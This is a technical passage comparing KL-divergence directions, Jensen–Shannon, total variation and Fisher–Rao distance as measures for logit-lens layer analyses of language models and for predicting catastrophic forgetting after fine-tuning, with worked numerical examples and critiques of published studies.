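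When two distributions hardly overlap, JS and total variation are near their maximum values, while KL can keep growing. For example, take a reference distribution of (0.99, 0.01) over two tokens and compare it with (0.01, 0.99) and then (0.0001, 0.9999). KL(reference ‖ compared) rises from 4.5 to 9.1 nats, but JS rises only from 0.64 to 0.66 and total variation from 0.98 to 0.99. A plot of distance from the final output can therefore look flat across a network's early layers in JS or total variation while still falling in KL.

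### "Forward" and "reverse"

Many authors name the direction of a KL divergence instead of writing out its arguments, and the names are unreliable. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* calls Σ P log(P/Q) the forward KL, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a penalty with the same formula the reverse KL. Both are internally consistent, because P is a fixed target and Q the approximation fitted to it in the first work, while P is the new model and Q the fixed reference in the second. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) also reserves "reverse" for the divergence whose first argument is the learned distribution.

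Amos and *CPGD* use different letters but share a fairly common convention, in which forward KL puts the fixed distribution first. This convention assumes that training adjusts one distribution while the other stays fixed. When a researcher compares two saved checkpoints, neither is being trained and either could be the reference, so "forward KL between the checkpoints" could mean either of two numbers, which for model B would be 0.0172 and 0.0441.

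The nicknames for the two directions add to the confusion. Minimising KL(reference ‖ model), which is called mode-covering, tends to spread the model's probability over everything that is likely under the reference. Minimising KL(model ‖ reference), usually called zero-forcing, allows the model to settle on one part of the reference distribution, but the model must avoid anything with zero probability under the reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead calls KL(reference ‖ model) "zero-forcing", in the same sentence that correctly describes it as covering the reference. Both nicknames describe what happens when a model of limited flexibility is trained to minimise the divergence, not how to interpret a divergence measured between two existing models.

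The model that generates the tokens determines which KL divergence an average log ratio estimates, so the written-out ratio alone can mislead. Lambert's *Q&A 2*, a set of corrections to a course based on the textbook, discusses a slide on training a student model to imitate a teacher. The slide showed the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. This looks like part of KL(teacher ‖ student), and its average would estimate that divergence if the tokens came from the teacher. They came from the student, so the average estimates −KL(student ‖ teacher).

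## Does a hidden layer look more like the input or more like the output?

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the layers of GPT-2 and plotted KL(final ‖ layer), with the model's final next-token distribution as the reference. The plots also included the input, which is the token's embedding before the first layer, read through the same lens. The divergence was very high for the input, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then fell smoothly through the remaining layers. nostalgebraist concluded that one layer turned the input into something more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. On this account, GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately and works on predictions from then on.

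This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers to resemble the output, with a gradual change in between. It was also hard to reconcile with an example in the same post. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared only in the last few layers, even though the model must have kept some record of such a rare word to copy it.

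### The objection and the revision

The plots measured only divergence from the output. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so most layers might be close to both the input and the output. With a true distance, the plots would have been enough to rule this out. If the input is 30 units from the output and a layer is 8 units from the output, the layer must be at least 22 units from the input.

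Under KL, a layer can be close to both the input and the output even when the two are far apart. If a layer's readout is the midpoint of the input and output distributions, KL(input ‖ layer) and KL(output ‖ layer) are the two terms that JS averages. Neither can exceed log 2, even if KL(output ‖ input) is 30.

nostalgebraist then added plots of KL(input ‖ layer) and of the input token's rank at each layer. There was still a fast jump after the input, but it was far smaller than the jump in KL(final ‖ layer) at the same point. The colour scale stopped at 30, a value that KL(input ‖ layer) never reached and that KL(final ‖ layer) far exceeded. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is fairly high for a token the model has no reason to predict next. The first "plasma" was strikingly well preserved. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve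 rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", the two pieces of "GPT", did not fit this explanation. Three commas in the same passage also fared very differently, so context matters as well as the token.

In the addendum, nostalgebraist withdrew the picture of a distribution that jumps away from the input and then travels smoothly to the output, because KL does not measure distances along a path. Three observations remained valid. The distribution changed quickly after the input, as both sets of plots showed, it gradually approached the final output, and the top-ranked tokens in GPT-2's early layers hardly ever matched the input. The post's overview still makes the stronger claim that GPT-2 does not keep its input, but the "plasma" plots are evidence against it.

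All of these plots put the reference first. Gurkenglas suggested trying the other direction too, but the post does not plot KL(layer ‖ final) or KL(layer ‖ input).

Part of the original jump would have appeared even if the first layer had erased everything. The lens decodes the input as a nearly certain prediction of the token just read, which is seldom the next token, so KL(final ‖ input) is very large. If the first layer had replaced this prediction with a uniform distribution over all 50,257 tokens, KL(final ‖ layer) would have dropped to at most 10.8 nats (log 50,257 minus the entropy of the final output). A drop from above 30 nats to about 10 therefore shows that the layer no longer gives a nearly certain prediction of the token just read, but not that it has begun to predict anything else.

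### When the reference is a single token

Choosing a divergence is simpler when we compare a layer with the input, because the input can be treated as a one-hot distribution, which gives one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. This is an approximation, since the lens's reading of the embedding is only close to one-hot. We write a for the probability that a layer's readout gives to the input token.

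| Measure | Value when the input is one-hot |
|---|---|
| KL(input ‖ layer) | −log a |
| TV | 1 − a |
| Fisher–Rao | 2 arccos √a |
| JS | log 2 + ½ a log a − ½ (1 + a) log(1 + a) |
| KL(layer ‖ input) | infinite unless a = 1 |

The input gives every token but one a probability of zero, so the KL(input ‖ layer) sum has only one term and the Fisher–Rao formula has only one product. For total variation, the input token's probability falls by 1 − a, and the other tokens' combined probability rises by the same amount. For JS, the midpoint gives each of the other tokens half its probability in the layer, so each contributes its layer probability times log 2. The sum of these contributions depends only on the other tokens' total probability, 1 − a.

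All four finite measures fall steadily as *a* rises, so for one token at one position they rank the layers in the same order. The choice among them therefore cannot change which layer looks most like the input. None of them depends on how a layer distributes the rest of its probability. Two layers with the same *a* are equally far from the input, even if one gives the rest to the correct next token and the other spreads it over irrelevant tokens.

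KL(layer ‖ input) cannot rank layers if the input is exactly one-hot. If the input is nearly one-hot, the divergence is finite, but its size depends mostly on how close to zero the input's other probabilities are.

The input token's rank, which nostalgebraist also plotted, is not a function of a and can conflict with all of these measures. For example, a token with probability 0.01 can rank first in a very flat distribution, while a token with probability 0.1 ranks second if another has 0.8.

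The finite measures also stop agreeing when a researcher averages over tokens. For example, layer X might give the input token a probability of 0.3 at each of two positions, while layer Y gives it 0.9 at one position and 0.001 at the other.

| Average over both positions | Layer X | Layer Y | Closer to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(input ‖ layer) | 1.20 | 3.51 | X |
| JS | 0.342 | 0.363 | X |
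| TV | 0.70 | 0.55 | Y |
| Fisher–Rao | 1.98 | 1.86 | Y |

KL penalises Y heavily for the token it has almost lost, while total variation gives more weight to the token it has kept. GPT-2 seems to behave somewhat like Y, since it preserves "plasma" far better than many other tokens. The choice of measure could therefore change how its layers rank when scores are averaged over a passage.

### One layer, two answers

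The original question involves two references, and here the measures can disagree about a single token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the distributions are:

- input: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)
- final output: (0.01, 0.90, 0.09)
- layer: (0.30, 0.05, 0.65)

| Measure | From the input | From the output | Layer looks more like |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ layer) | 1.10 | 2.39 | Input |
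| KL(layer ‖ reference) | 2.44 | 2.16 | Output |
| TV | 0.68 | 0.85 | Input |
| JS | 0.305 | 0.436 | Input |
| Fisher–Rao | 1.74 | 2.07 | Input |

The layer gives most of its probability to the third token, which has low probability under both references. This could happen partway through a two-step inference, when the layer represents an intermediate idea rather than the word just read or the answer. KL(reference ‖ layer) depends mainly on how much probability the layer gives to the reference's most probable token. The layer gives 0.30 to the input's top token and 0.05 to the output's, so by this measure it looks more like the input. KL(layer ‖ reference) depends mainly on how unlikely the third token is under each reference. Its probability is 0.09 under the output and 0.01 under the input, so by this measure the layer looks more like the output.

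The second result is sensitive to the exact input distribution. If the input were (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) instead, KL(layer ‖ input) would fall to 1.96, and the layer would be closer to the input by all five measures. If the input were exactly one-hot, KL(layer ‖ input) would be infinite for every layer that gave any probability to another token, so the layer would count as closer to the output however little it resembled it. KL(layer ‖ reference) alone is therefore very weak evidence that hidden layers look more like the output.

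The other measures have a milder bias in the same direction. A uniform readout carries no information about either reference, but under KL(reference ‖ layer) it is closer to the output than to the input, by the entropy of the output distribution. With GPT-2's vocabulary and an output entropy of 3 nats, it would be 10.8 nats from the input and 7.8 from the output. Under total variation, JS and Fisher–Rao, a uniform readout is also closer to any spread-out distribution than to a one-hot one. Before concluding that an early layer has moved towards the output, a researcher should check that the layer's readout is closer to the output than a uniform readout would be.

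### Networks as paths in a metric space

One way to answer the triangle-inequality objection is to keep the idea of a path but replace KL with a true metric, such as total variation, √JS or Fisher–Rao distance for next-token distributions. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, compared hidden states directly using angular CKA, the arccosine of the CKA similarity between two layers. Under this metric, a layer that only rotates or rescales its hidden states adds no length to the path, although a rotation could completely change a logit-lens readout.

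The triangle inequality isn't enough to make a path meaningful. A rule that puts any two different objects at a distance of 1 obeys it, but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Lange and colleagues therefore also require the distance between two points to equal the length of the shortest path between them. Fisher–Rao distance meets this condition by definition, but √JS does not. For two distributions with no token in common, √JS is 0.83, while the shortest path between them, measured in many small steps of √JS, is 1.11 long. Even a network that took this shortest path would therefore appear to travel a third farther than necessary.

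Lange and colleagues trained image classifiers of various widths and depths and traced each network's path from the images to the correct labels. They mostly used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The layers approached the labels gradually but indirectly, with successive steps meeting at roughly a right angle. In wide, shallow networks, training made the corners sharper, although the researchers had expected it to straighten the path. Wider networks deviated less from the direct route.

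The researchers repeated the analysis with a second metric, which rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining angle. The paths were indirect by that metric too. This tests whether the result depends on the choice of metric, though the researchers acknowledge that the paths might be short under a metric they did not try. They also suggest that the ideal measure for their purpose would be the complexity of the function that turns one layer's states into another's. That measure would probably not be a metric, because a function can be simpler than its inverse.

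Using a metric makes it legitimate to add and subtract distances, but we still have to choose which distance to use. Angular CKA also compares layers over a whole set of inputs, so it can't show whether a layer has preserved one particular word.

Several newer studies of language models measure paths with the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between hidden states. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses the ratio between the length of a token's path through the layers and the direct distance between its ends. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the same ratio but leaves out the input embedding, so its paths begin after the jump that nostalgebraist described. Euclidean distance is a metric and has the shortest-path property, but hidden states in many models grow longer with depth, so the last few steps can make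 up most of the path's length.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) tracks the cosine similarity of neighbouring layers as well as Euclidean length. Growth in length does not affect cosine similarity, but cosine distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps have cosine distances of 0.29 each, while the distance from the first vector to the last is 1. The angle itself satisfies the inequality, which is why angular CKA uses the arccosine.

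### How long newer models resemble their input

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found that Gemma-2-2B's layers shift from resembling the input to resembling the output, as nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2. Using 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, they counted how often the five top-ranked tokens at each layer included the input token or the actual next token. Early layers matched the input and late layers matched the next token, with the shift at around layer 17 of 26. In between, many positions decoded to neither token but to fragments such as "AddTagHelper". In one passage, the word "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20. Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and output, but this does not explain the contrast with GPT-2, which does the same.

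Lys and colleagues then checked the result with continuous measures and on two more models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They computed the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the embeddings of the input token and the next token. They also measured how far the hidden state had moved along the line from the input token's embedding to the next token's. The shift appeared in all three models, but at different depths. The cosine result is better evidence, because any hidden state has a position on the line, even one that resembles neither token.

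The finding therefore holds when the measure changes, but all the measures use the true next token as the target. The model may predict a different token, so its hidden states may begin to match its output at a different layer from the one where they begin to match the true next token.

On this evidence, GPT-2's rapid loss of input-like readouts is not typical. The logit lens also returned the input token in many layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up the input embedding closest to each hidden state by cosine distance and found that the result stopped being informative at about layer 8. It did not repeat the lookup with another distance.

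A hidden state can also resemble both the input and the output. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared hidden states with their own endpoints (the states they become by the last layer) and with the endpoints of other texts. In all six models, hidden states at the first measured layer were already closer on average to their own endpoints than to those of other texts, by both cosine and Euclidean distance.

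Some of this early resemblance to the output comes from the input. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, by cosine distance, 36 per cent of the other texts' endpoints were serious competitors when those texts ended in the same token, compared with about 6 per cent when they ended in a different one. The last token evidently leaves a trace that survives to the end of the network and makes the first and last layers look alike. Removing the direction of the token's embedding from the hidden states affected the Euclidean result more than the cosine one.

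### How layers approach the output

Most recent depth curves use the final output as the reference. Csordás and colleagues describe theirs as the KL divergence "between" the logit-lens prediction and the final one, but they don't give the order of the arguments. They also plotted how many of their top five tokens the two predictions share, and this overlap began to rise at about the depth where the divergence began to fall. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same two measures to the Qwen-2.5 family.

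The top-ranked token and the KL divergence from the final output do not always change together. In the protein models that Siji and colleagues studied, the top token often stopped changing well before the last layer, while the divergence continued to fall. A researcher who tracked only the top token would conclude that the late layers do little, but might think the prediction was still open if they tracked only the divergence.

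*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a sharper contrast when comparing two uses of the same ambiguous word. In all three models tested, the cosine distance between the two hidden states peaked in the middle layers and then partly declined, while the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions grew towards the output. This disagreement comes from the readout rather than the divergence, because cosine distance compared the hidden states and KL compared predictions decoded from them. In Llama-3.2-3B, some KL values in the final layers were not finite, so the researchers switched to a rank-based statistical test.

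Layers do not always approach the output steadily. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. About two-thirds of the way through every network, the logit lens gave a very high probability to words for family relations. In almost all the models, this probability dipped again in the final layers, and the entropy of the prediction rose. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, was right up to half the time on the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10 per cent of the time at the output, where its top token was often a blank to be filled in. (The researchers suspect that the prompt format is partly to blame.)

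Curth and colleagues tracked probabilities, accuracy and entropy rather than a divergence. If the same behaviour were plotted as the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final output, the curve could look quite different depending on the direction of KL. Suppose the final output is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a middle layer is hesitant at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and a later layer is overconfident at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). KL(final ‖ layer) rises from 0.19 nats at the middle layer to 0.30 at the later one, while KL(layer ‖ final) falls from 0.22 to 0.15.

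| | Hesitant layer | Overconfident layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(final ‖ layer) | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |
| KL(layer ‖ final) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0 |

The two directions of KL divergence suggest different conclusions about the same three predictions. KL(final ‖ layer) rises before it falls, so the network seems to move away from its final answer and then return. KL(layer ‖ final) falls at every step, which looks like steady refinement.

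Some studies support a depth curve with other evidence. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) added a lookup memory to a language model with 2 billion parameters so that its early layers would not have to reconstruct common phrases. KL(final ‖ layer) was higher than in the unmodified model at layer 1 but lower at most middle and later layers, which suggests that the prediction forms earlier. This is not conclusive, because each model's curve uses its own final output as the reference, and those outputs may differ in entropy. But CKA, which doesn't depend on the final output, matched many of the new model's middle layers to layers two or three positions deeper in the unmodified model. A version of the new model trained with 23 layers instead of 24 still averaged higher than the unmodified model on five benchmarks (0.521 against 0.515), although it did worse on two of them.

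*Vertical Fusion* (2026) compared pairs of layers in image classifiers using the JS divergence between their predictions and the cosine distance between their logits, and found the same trend with both. It rescaled each layer's logits before computing the JS divergence, which removed some of the differences in confidence that could have made the two measures disagree.

### A published reversal

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest published case of a conclusion that changes with the divergence. It tests whether a model is more likely to answer correctly when it revises its predictions until late in the network. A token counts as settled at the first layer where the JS divergence between that layer's readout and the final output is 0.5 or less. The "deep-thinking ratio" of a response is the share of its tokens that settle only in roughly the last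 15 per cent of layers. The researchers sorted responses into five groups by this ratio and measured the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the groups. They then repeated the analysis with two other measures in place of JS, on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, using questions from two mathematics competitions.

| Measure of distance from the final layer | Correlation with accuracy, AIME 2025 | Correlation with accuracy, HMMT 2025 |
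|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL(final ‖ layer) | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |

On AIME, late settling is associated with correct answers when measured with JS and with wrong answers when measured with KL. Chen and colleagues suggest that KL is unreliable here because early layers have flat distributions, which can make the divergence artificially small. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because when the final output is confident, a flat layer gives the output's top token very little probability, which makes KL(final ‖ layer) large.

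The threshold is a more likely cause, because Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for all three measures. When the final output is nearly certain of one token, the one-hot formulas apply, with the output token in place of the input token. JS and KL(final ‖ layer) then rank the layers identically, so any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. A KL threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a JS threshold of about 0.16, in either nats or bits, so a layer had to come much closer to the output under KL before a token counted as settled. The KL threshold equivalent to a JS threshold of 0.5 is about 2.1 if both are in nats, or 1.8 if both are in bits.

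Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. On a smaller model and a set of science questions, lowering the JS threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 was enough to flatten the relationship with accuracy. Varying the KL threshold as well would help test the threshold's effect, but the published comparison uses only one value for it. The comparison also covers only one model and two sets of questions, and each correlation is based on five groups.

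The definition of settling may matter too. Chen and colleagues count a token as settled once it has come close to the output, even if later layers move away again. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) counts a token as settled only from the layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. The two rules can give very different depths when a network's prediction comes close to the final output early, moves away and then returns.

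## How far has a model moved from an earlier checkpoint, and which measure predicts what it lost?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can look for it by retesting old skills, but a general-purpose model has too many to retest them all. A divergence from the base model would be a convenient substitute if it predicted forgetting, because developers could compute it from the new task's prompts alone, without a lens. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well this and other measures of change predict forgetting.

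Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more on the unrelated benchmarks, especially when the new task was mathematics.

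### The toy task

Finding out what explains this difference takes hundreds of training runs, which would be expensive with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 6. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, where the task is to classify pictures of clothing by type. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

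In reinforcement learning, any digit of the right parity counted as correct. One version of supervised fine-tuning taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another taught it to answer 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The researchers varied the learning rate and included checkpoints from the middle of training, which gave them about 500 networks per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

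| Measure of change in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

(L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, and L2 distance is Euclidean distance.)

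The two supervised labellings and reinforcement learning all fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL(base ‖ tuned), although they forgot different amounts for the same accuracy on the new task. This is stronger evidence for the measure than its high R², because within one training method almost anything that grows during training will rise along with forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its base, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they trained a second network on the answers of one trained by reinforcement learning, it matched the first network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. Forgetting in this task seems to depend on the distribution the network ends up with, not the method that produced it.

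The case for one direction of KL over the other is much weaker. Their R² values differ by only 0.03. Two measures that ranked every network identically could still have different R² values, because a quadratic fit also depends on the shape of each measure's relationship with forgetting. A rank correlation would avoid this problem. The comparison also leaves out Jensen–Shannon divergence and Fisher–Rao distance.

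The experiment with the closest correct labels doesn't settle the direction of the KL divergence either. Shenfeld and colleagues define those labels as the ones that minimise KL(base ‖ labels) while giving wrong digits no probability. Taken literally, this divergence is infinite for every candidate, because the base network gives wrong digits some probability. If we drop the infinite terms, the best candidate keeps the base network's probabilities for the correct digits and rescales them to sum to one. The same distribution minimises KL(labels ‖ base), so the experiment would have used the same labels with either direction.

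The task itself may favour KL(base ‖ tuned). Suppose the base network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, and supervised fine-tuning trains it to always answer 0. An early checkpoint gives 0 a probability of 0.96 and the other four digits 0.01 each. A later one gives 0 a probability of 0.9996 and the other four 0.0001 each.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
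| KL(base ‖ tuned) | 2.08 | 5.76 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Total variation | 0.76 | 0.80 |

By the early checkpoint, KL(tuned ‖ base) and total variation have nearly reached their limits for this base, but KL(base ‖ tuned) can keep growing if the network forgets more about clothing as training continues. This may partly explain why KL(base ‖ tuned) has a higher R², and its advantage could be smaller on a task that doesn't push the probability of correct answers towards zero.

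For the language models, the quadratic fit between KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They note that the fit's errors average zero, but this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it is not evidence about what caused the scatter. The ranking of the measures comes only from the toy task. The R² of 0.71 shows that KL is informative for language models too, but not that it is more informative than total variation or a measure of hidden states.

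### Why activation change predicted poorly

The toy network's activations changed during fine-tuning, but Shenfeld and colleagues rejected activation change as a predictor of forgetting because the same distance went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods. One likely reason is that a raw distance weights all changes equally, including those that don't affect an old skill.

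Their appendix on representation drift reports a different result for hidden states in language models. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned versions on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task, then compared the hidden states with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that considers only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities among those neighbours is unchanged. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

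So hidden states can separate the method that forgets more from the one that forgets less. Like CKA and unlike a raw distance, CKNNA stays the same when the hidden states are rotated, which may be why it did better. But the appendix compares the two training methods and doesn't fit CKNNA to forgetting across many runs, so we don't know whether CKNNA would beat the raw distance's R² of 0.55. The low scores in the table are evidence only against raw distances in one small network.

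### Tests on other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model separately on instruction following, general knowledge, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For each task, they used reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, collected before training. Across the 18 results, the correlation between KL(base ‖ tuned) and forgetting was 0.52, which they call moderate.

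This figure pools three tasks with very different KL values. The same published numbers give much higher correlations within each task.

| Task | Range of KL(base ‖ tuned) | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.5 to 61.1 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.4 to 48.4 | 0.90 |
| Countdown | 34.9 to 1,254.7 | 0.90 |
| All three pooled | 0.4 to 1,254.7 | 0.52 |

On Countdown, even reinforcement learning produced a KL of 70.6 in the Llama model, which lost nothing on its other tasks. After learning general knowledge from its own answers, the same model had a KL of only 39.3, but its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 percentage points. A threshold for acceptable KL on one task would therefore be useless on another. Values above a thousand are almost certainly sums over whole responses, so differences in response length may explain part of the gap between tasks.

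The within-task correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each comes from only six results and reinforcement learning has both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case. KL is much worse at ranking the two supervised methods. The method with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons, one for each model on each task. For example, Qwen had a larger KL after learning general knowledge from the larger model's answers than from its own (9.2 against 3.0), but lost less accuracy elsewhere (11.9 points against 14.0).

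Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the prediction on models that had to learn from documents. One set of documents, KUP, consists of invented news stories that change facts about the world, and the other, BioASQ, is biomedical. They measured KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with losses in instruction following and mathematics, but did not state the order of the KL's arguments.

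| Model and documents | Correlation with loss in following instructions | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues say that these results challenge the claim that KL is a strong predictor, but acknowledge that each correlation comes from only six models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, and none of these is that large. For a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that more drift goes with less forgetting, but they do show that a developer with a handful of supervised runs can't rely on KL to identify the least damaged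 model.

The tests also differ in what KL measures. ParityMNIST has many equally correct answers, so a network can solve it without moving far. A model that learns new facts has to change its predictions about them, so KL on the training documents includes this desirable change. This comparison didn't include reinforcement learning, so it lacks the contrast that KL captured best elsewhere. There was also sometimes little forgetting to predict. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on BioASQ left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25.

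KL on the new task also doesn't indicate which skills a model will lose. After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage known as post-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills that improved most in this stage were the ones that later fine-tuning damaged most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth.

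Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain and the loss both include the score before fine-tuning, so an error in that score moves both in the same direction. But measurement error can't explain the whole pattern. Post-training had raised Llama's instruction-following score from 15.6 to 85.3, far more than any plausible error, and fine-tuning on KUP cut it to 68.1.

### A divergence to minimise and a divergence to measure

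Training also uses KL, but usually with a different reference distribution from the KL(base ‖ tuned) that researchers use to predict forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(training answers ‖ model). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model minimises KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the base model's distribution with high-scoring answers made more likely.

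Supervised fine-tuning forgets more, even though it minimises the direction of KL nicknamed "mode-covering", which suggests that it should forget less. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why. The simulated model produces a single number instead of text. The target distribution has an old mode, a bell curve centred on −3 with 75 per cent of the probability, and a new mode centred on 3.5 with the rest. The model starts with two bell curves, one at −3.5, which nearly covers the old mode, and one at 0.5, short of the new mode.

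The supervised run learns from samples of the new mode. Making those samples more likely takes probability from the model's old curve, because the total must stay at one. When the model's overlap with the new mode had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.12. The reinforcement-learning run minimises KL(model ‖ target) and learns from the model's own samples. Samples from the old curve already fall where the target is high, so training leaves that curve largely intact while the other curve moves to the new mode.

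The result reverses if the model has only one bell curve, because that curve has to leave the old mode to reach the new one. Reinforcement learning then loses slightly more overlap than supervised fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64). Even with two curves, reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the second curve begins too far from the new mode. Minimising KL(model ‖ target) therefore protects old knowledge only if the model can learn the new task with a part of its distribution that doesn't hold the old knowledge. Chen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that real language models are more like the two-curve case, but the simulation can't show this.

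The two runs also differ in more than the direction of KL. The supervised run never sees a sample from the old mode. If it learned from the whole target, three-quarters of its samples would come from the old mode, and a perfect match to the target would minimise both directions of KL. Some of the forgetting in the simulation comes from this missing data. (The simulation also measures forgetting with total variation, in effect, because the loss of overlap is a rescaled increase in total variation. So KL is what it minimises, but not what it measures.)

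Experiments with real models support the view that forgetting depends largely on the training data. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found little change in forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, models forgot much less when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning.

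Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. Under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever perfect solution has the smallest KL(tuned ‖ base). If the model can represent any distribution, this solution keeps the base model's probabilities for correct answers, rescaled to sum to one. For a base model that is right 10 per cent of the time, KL(tuned ‖ base) is log 10, or 2.3 nats. KL(base ‖ tuned), the best predictor in the toy task, is infinite because the solution gives wrong answers zero probability. A real model only approaches this solution, but its KL(base ‖ tuned) grows as it gets closer. The theorem does not by itself explain the main empirical finding, because that finding is about KL(base ‖ tuned) and the theorem is about KL(tuned ‖ base).

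Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning has had mixed results. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Llama on KUP, it scored 64.9 for following instructions with the penalty and 68.1 without it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues had much more success in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first taught a model the question format using facts it already knew, saved a copy, and then penalised KL(saved copy ‖ model) while the model learned new facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 without the penalty. In a related experiment, a penalty on only the saved copy's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect. These studies used different data, penalty strengths and reference models, so they don't show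 which difference explains the mixed results.

### When many measures agree

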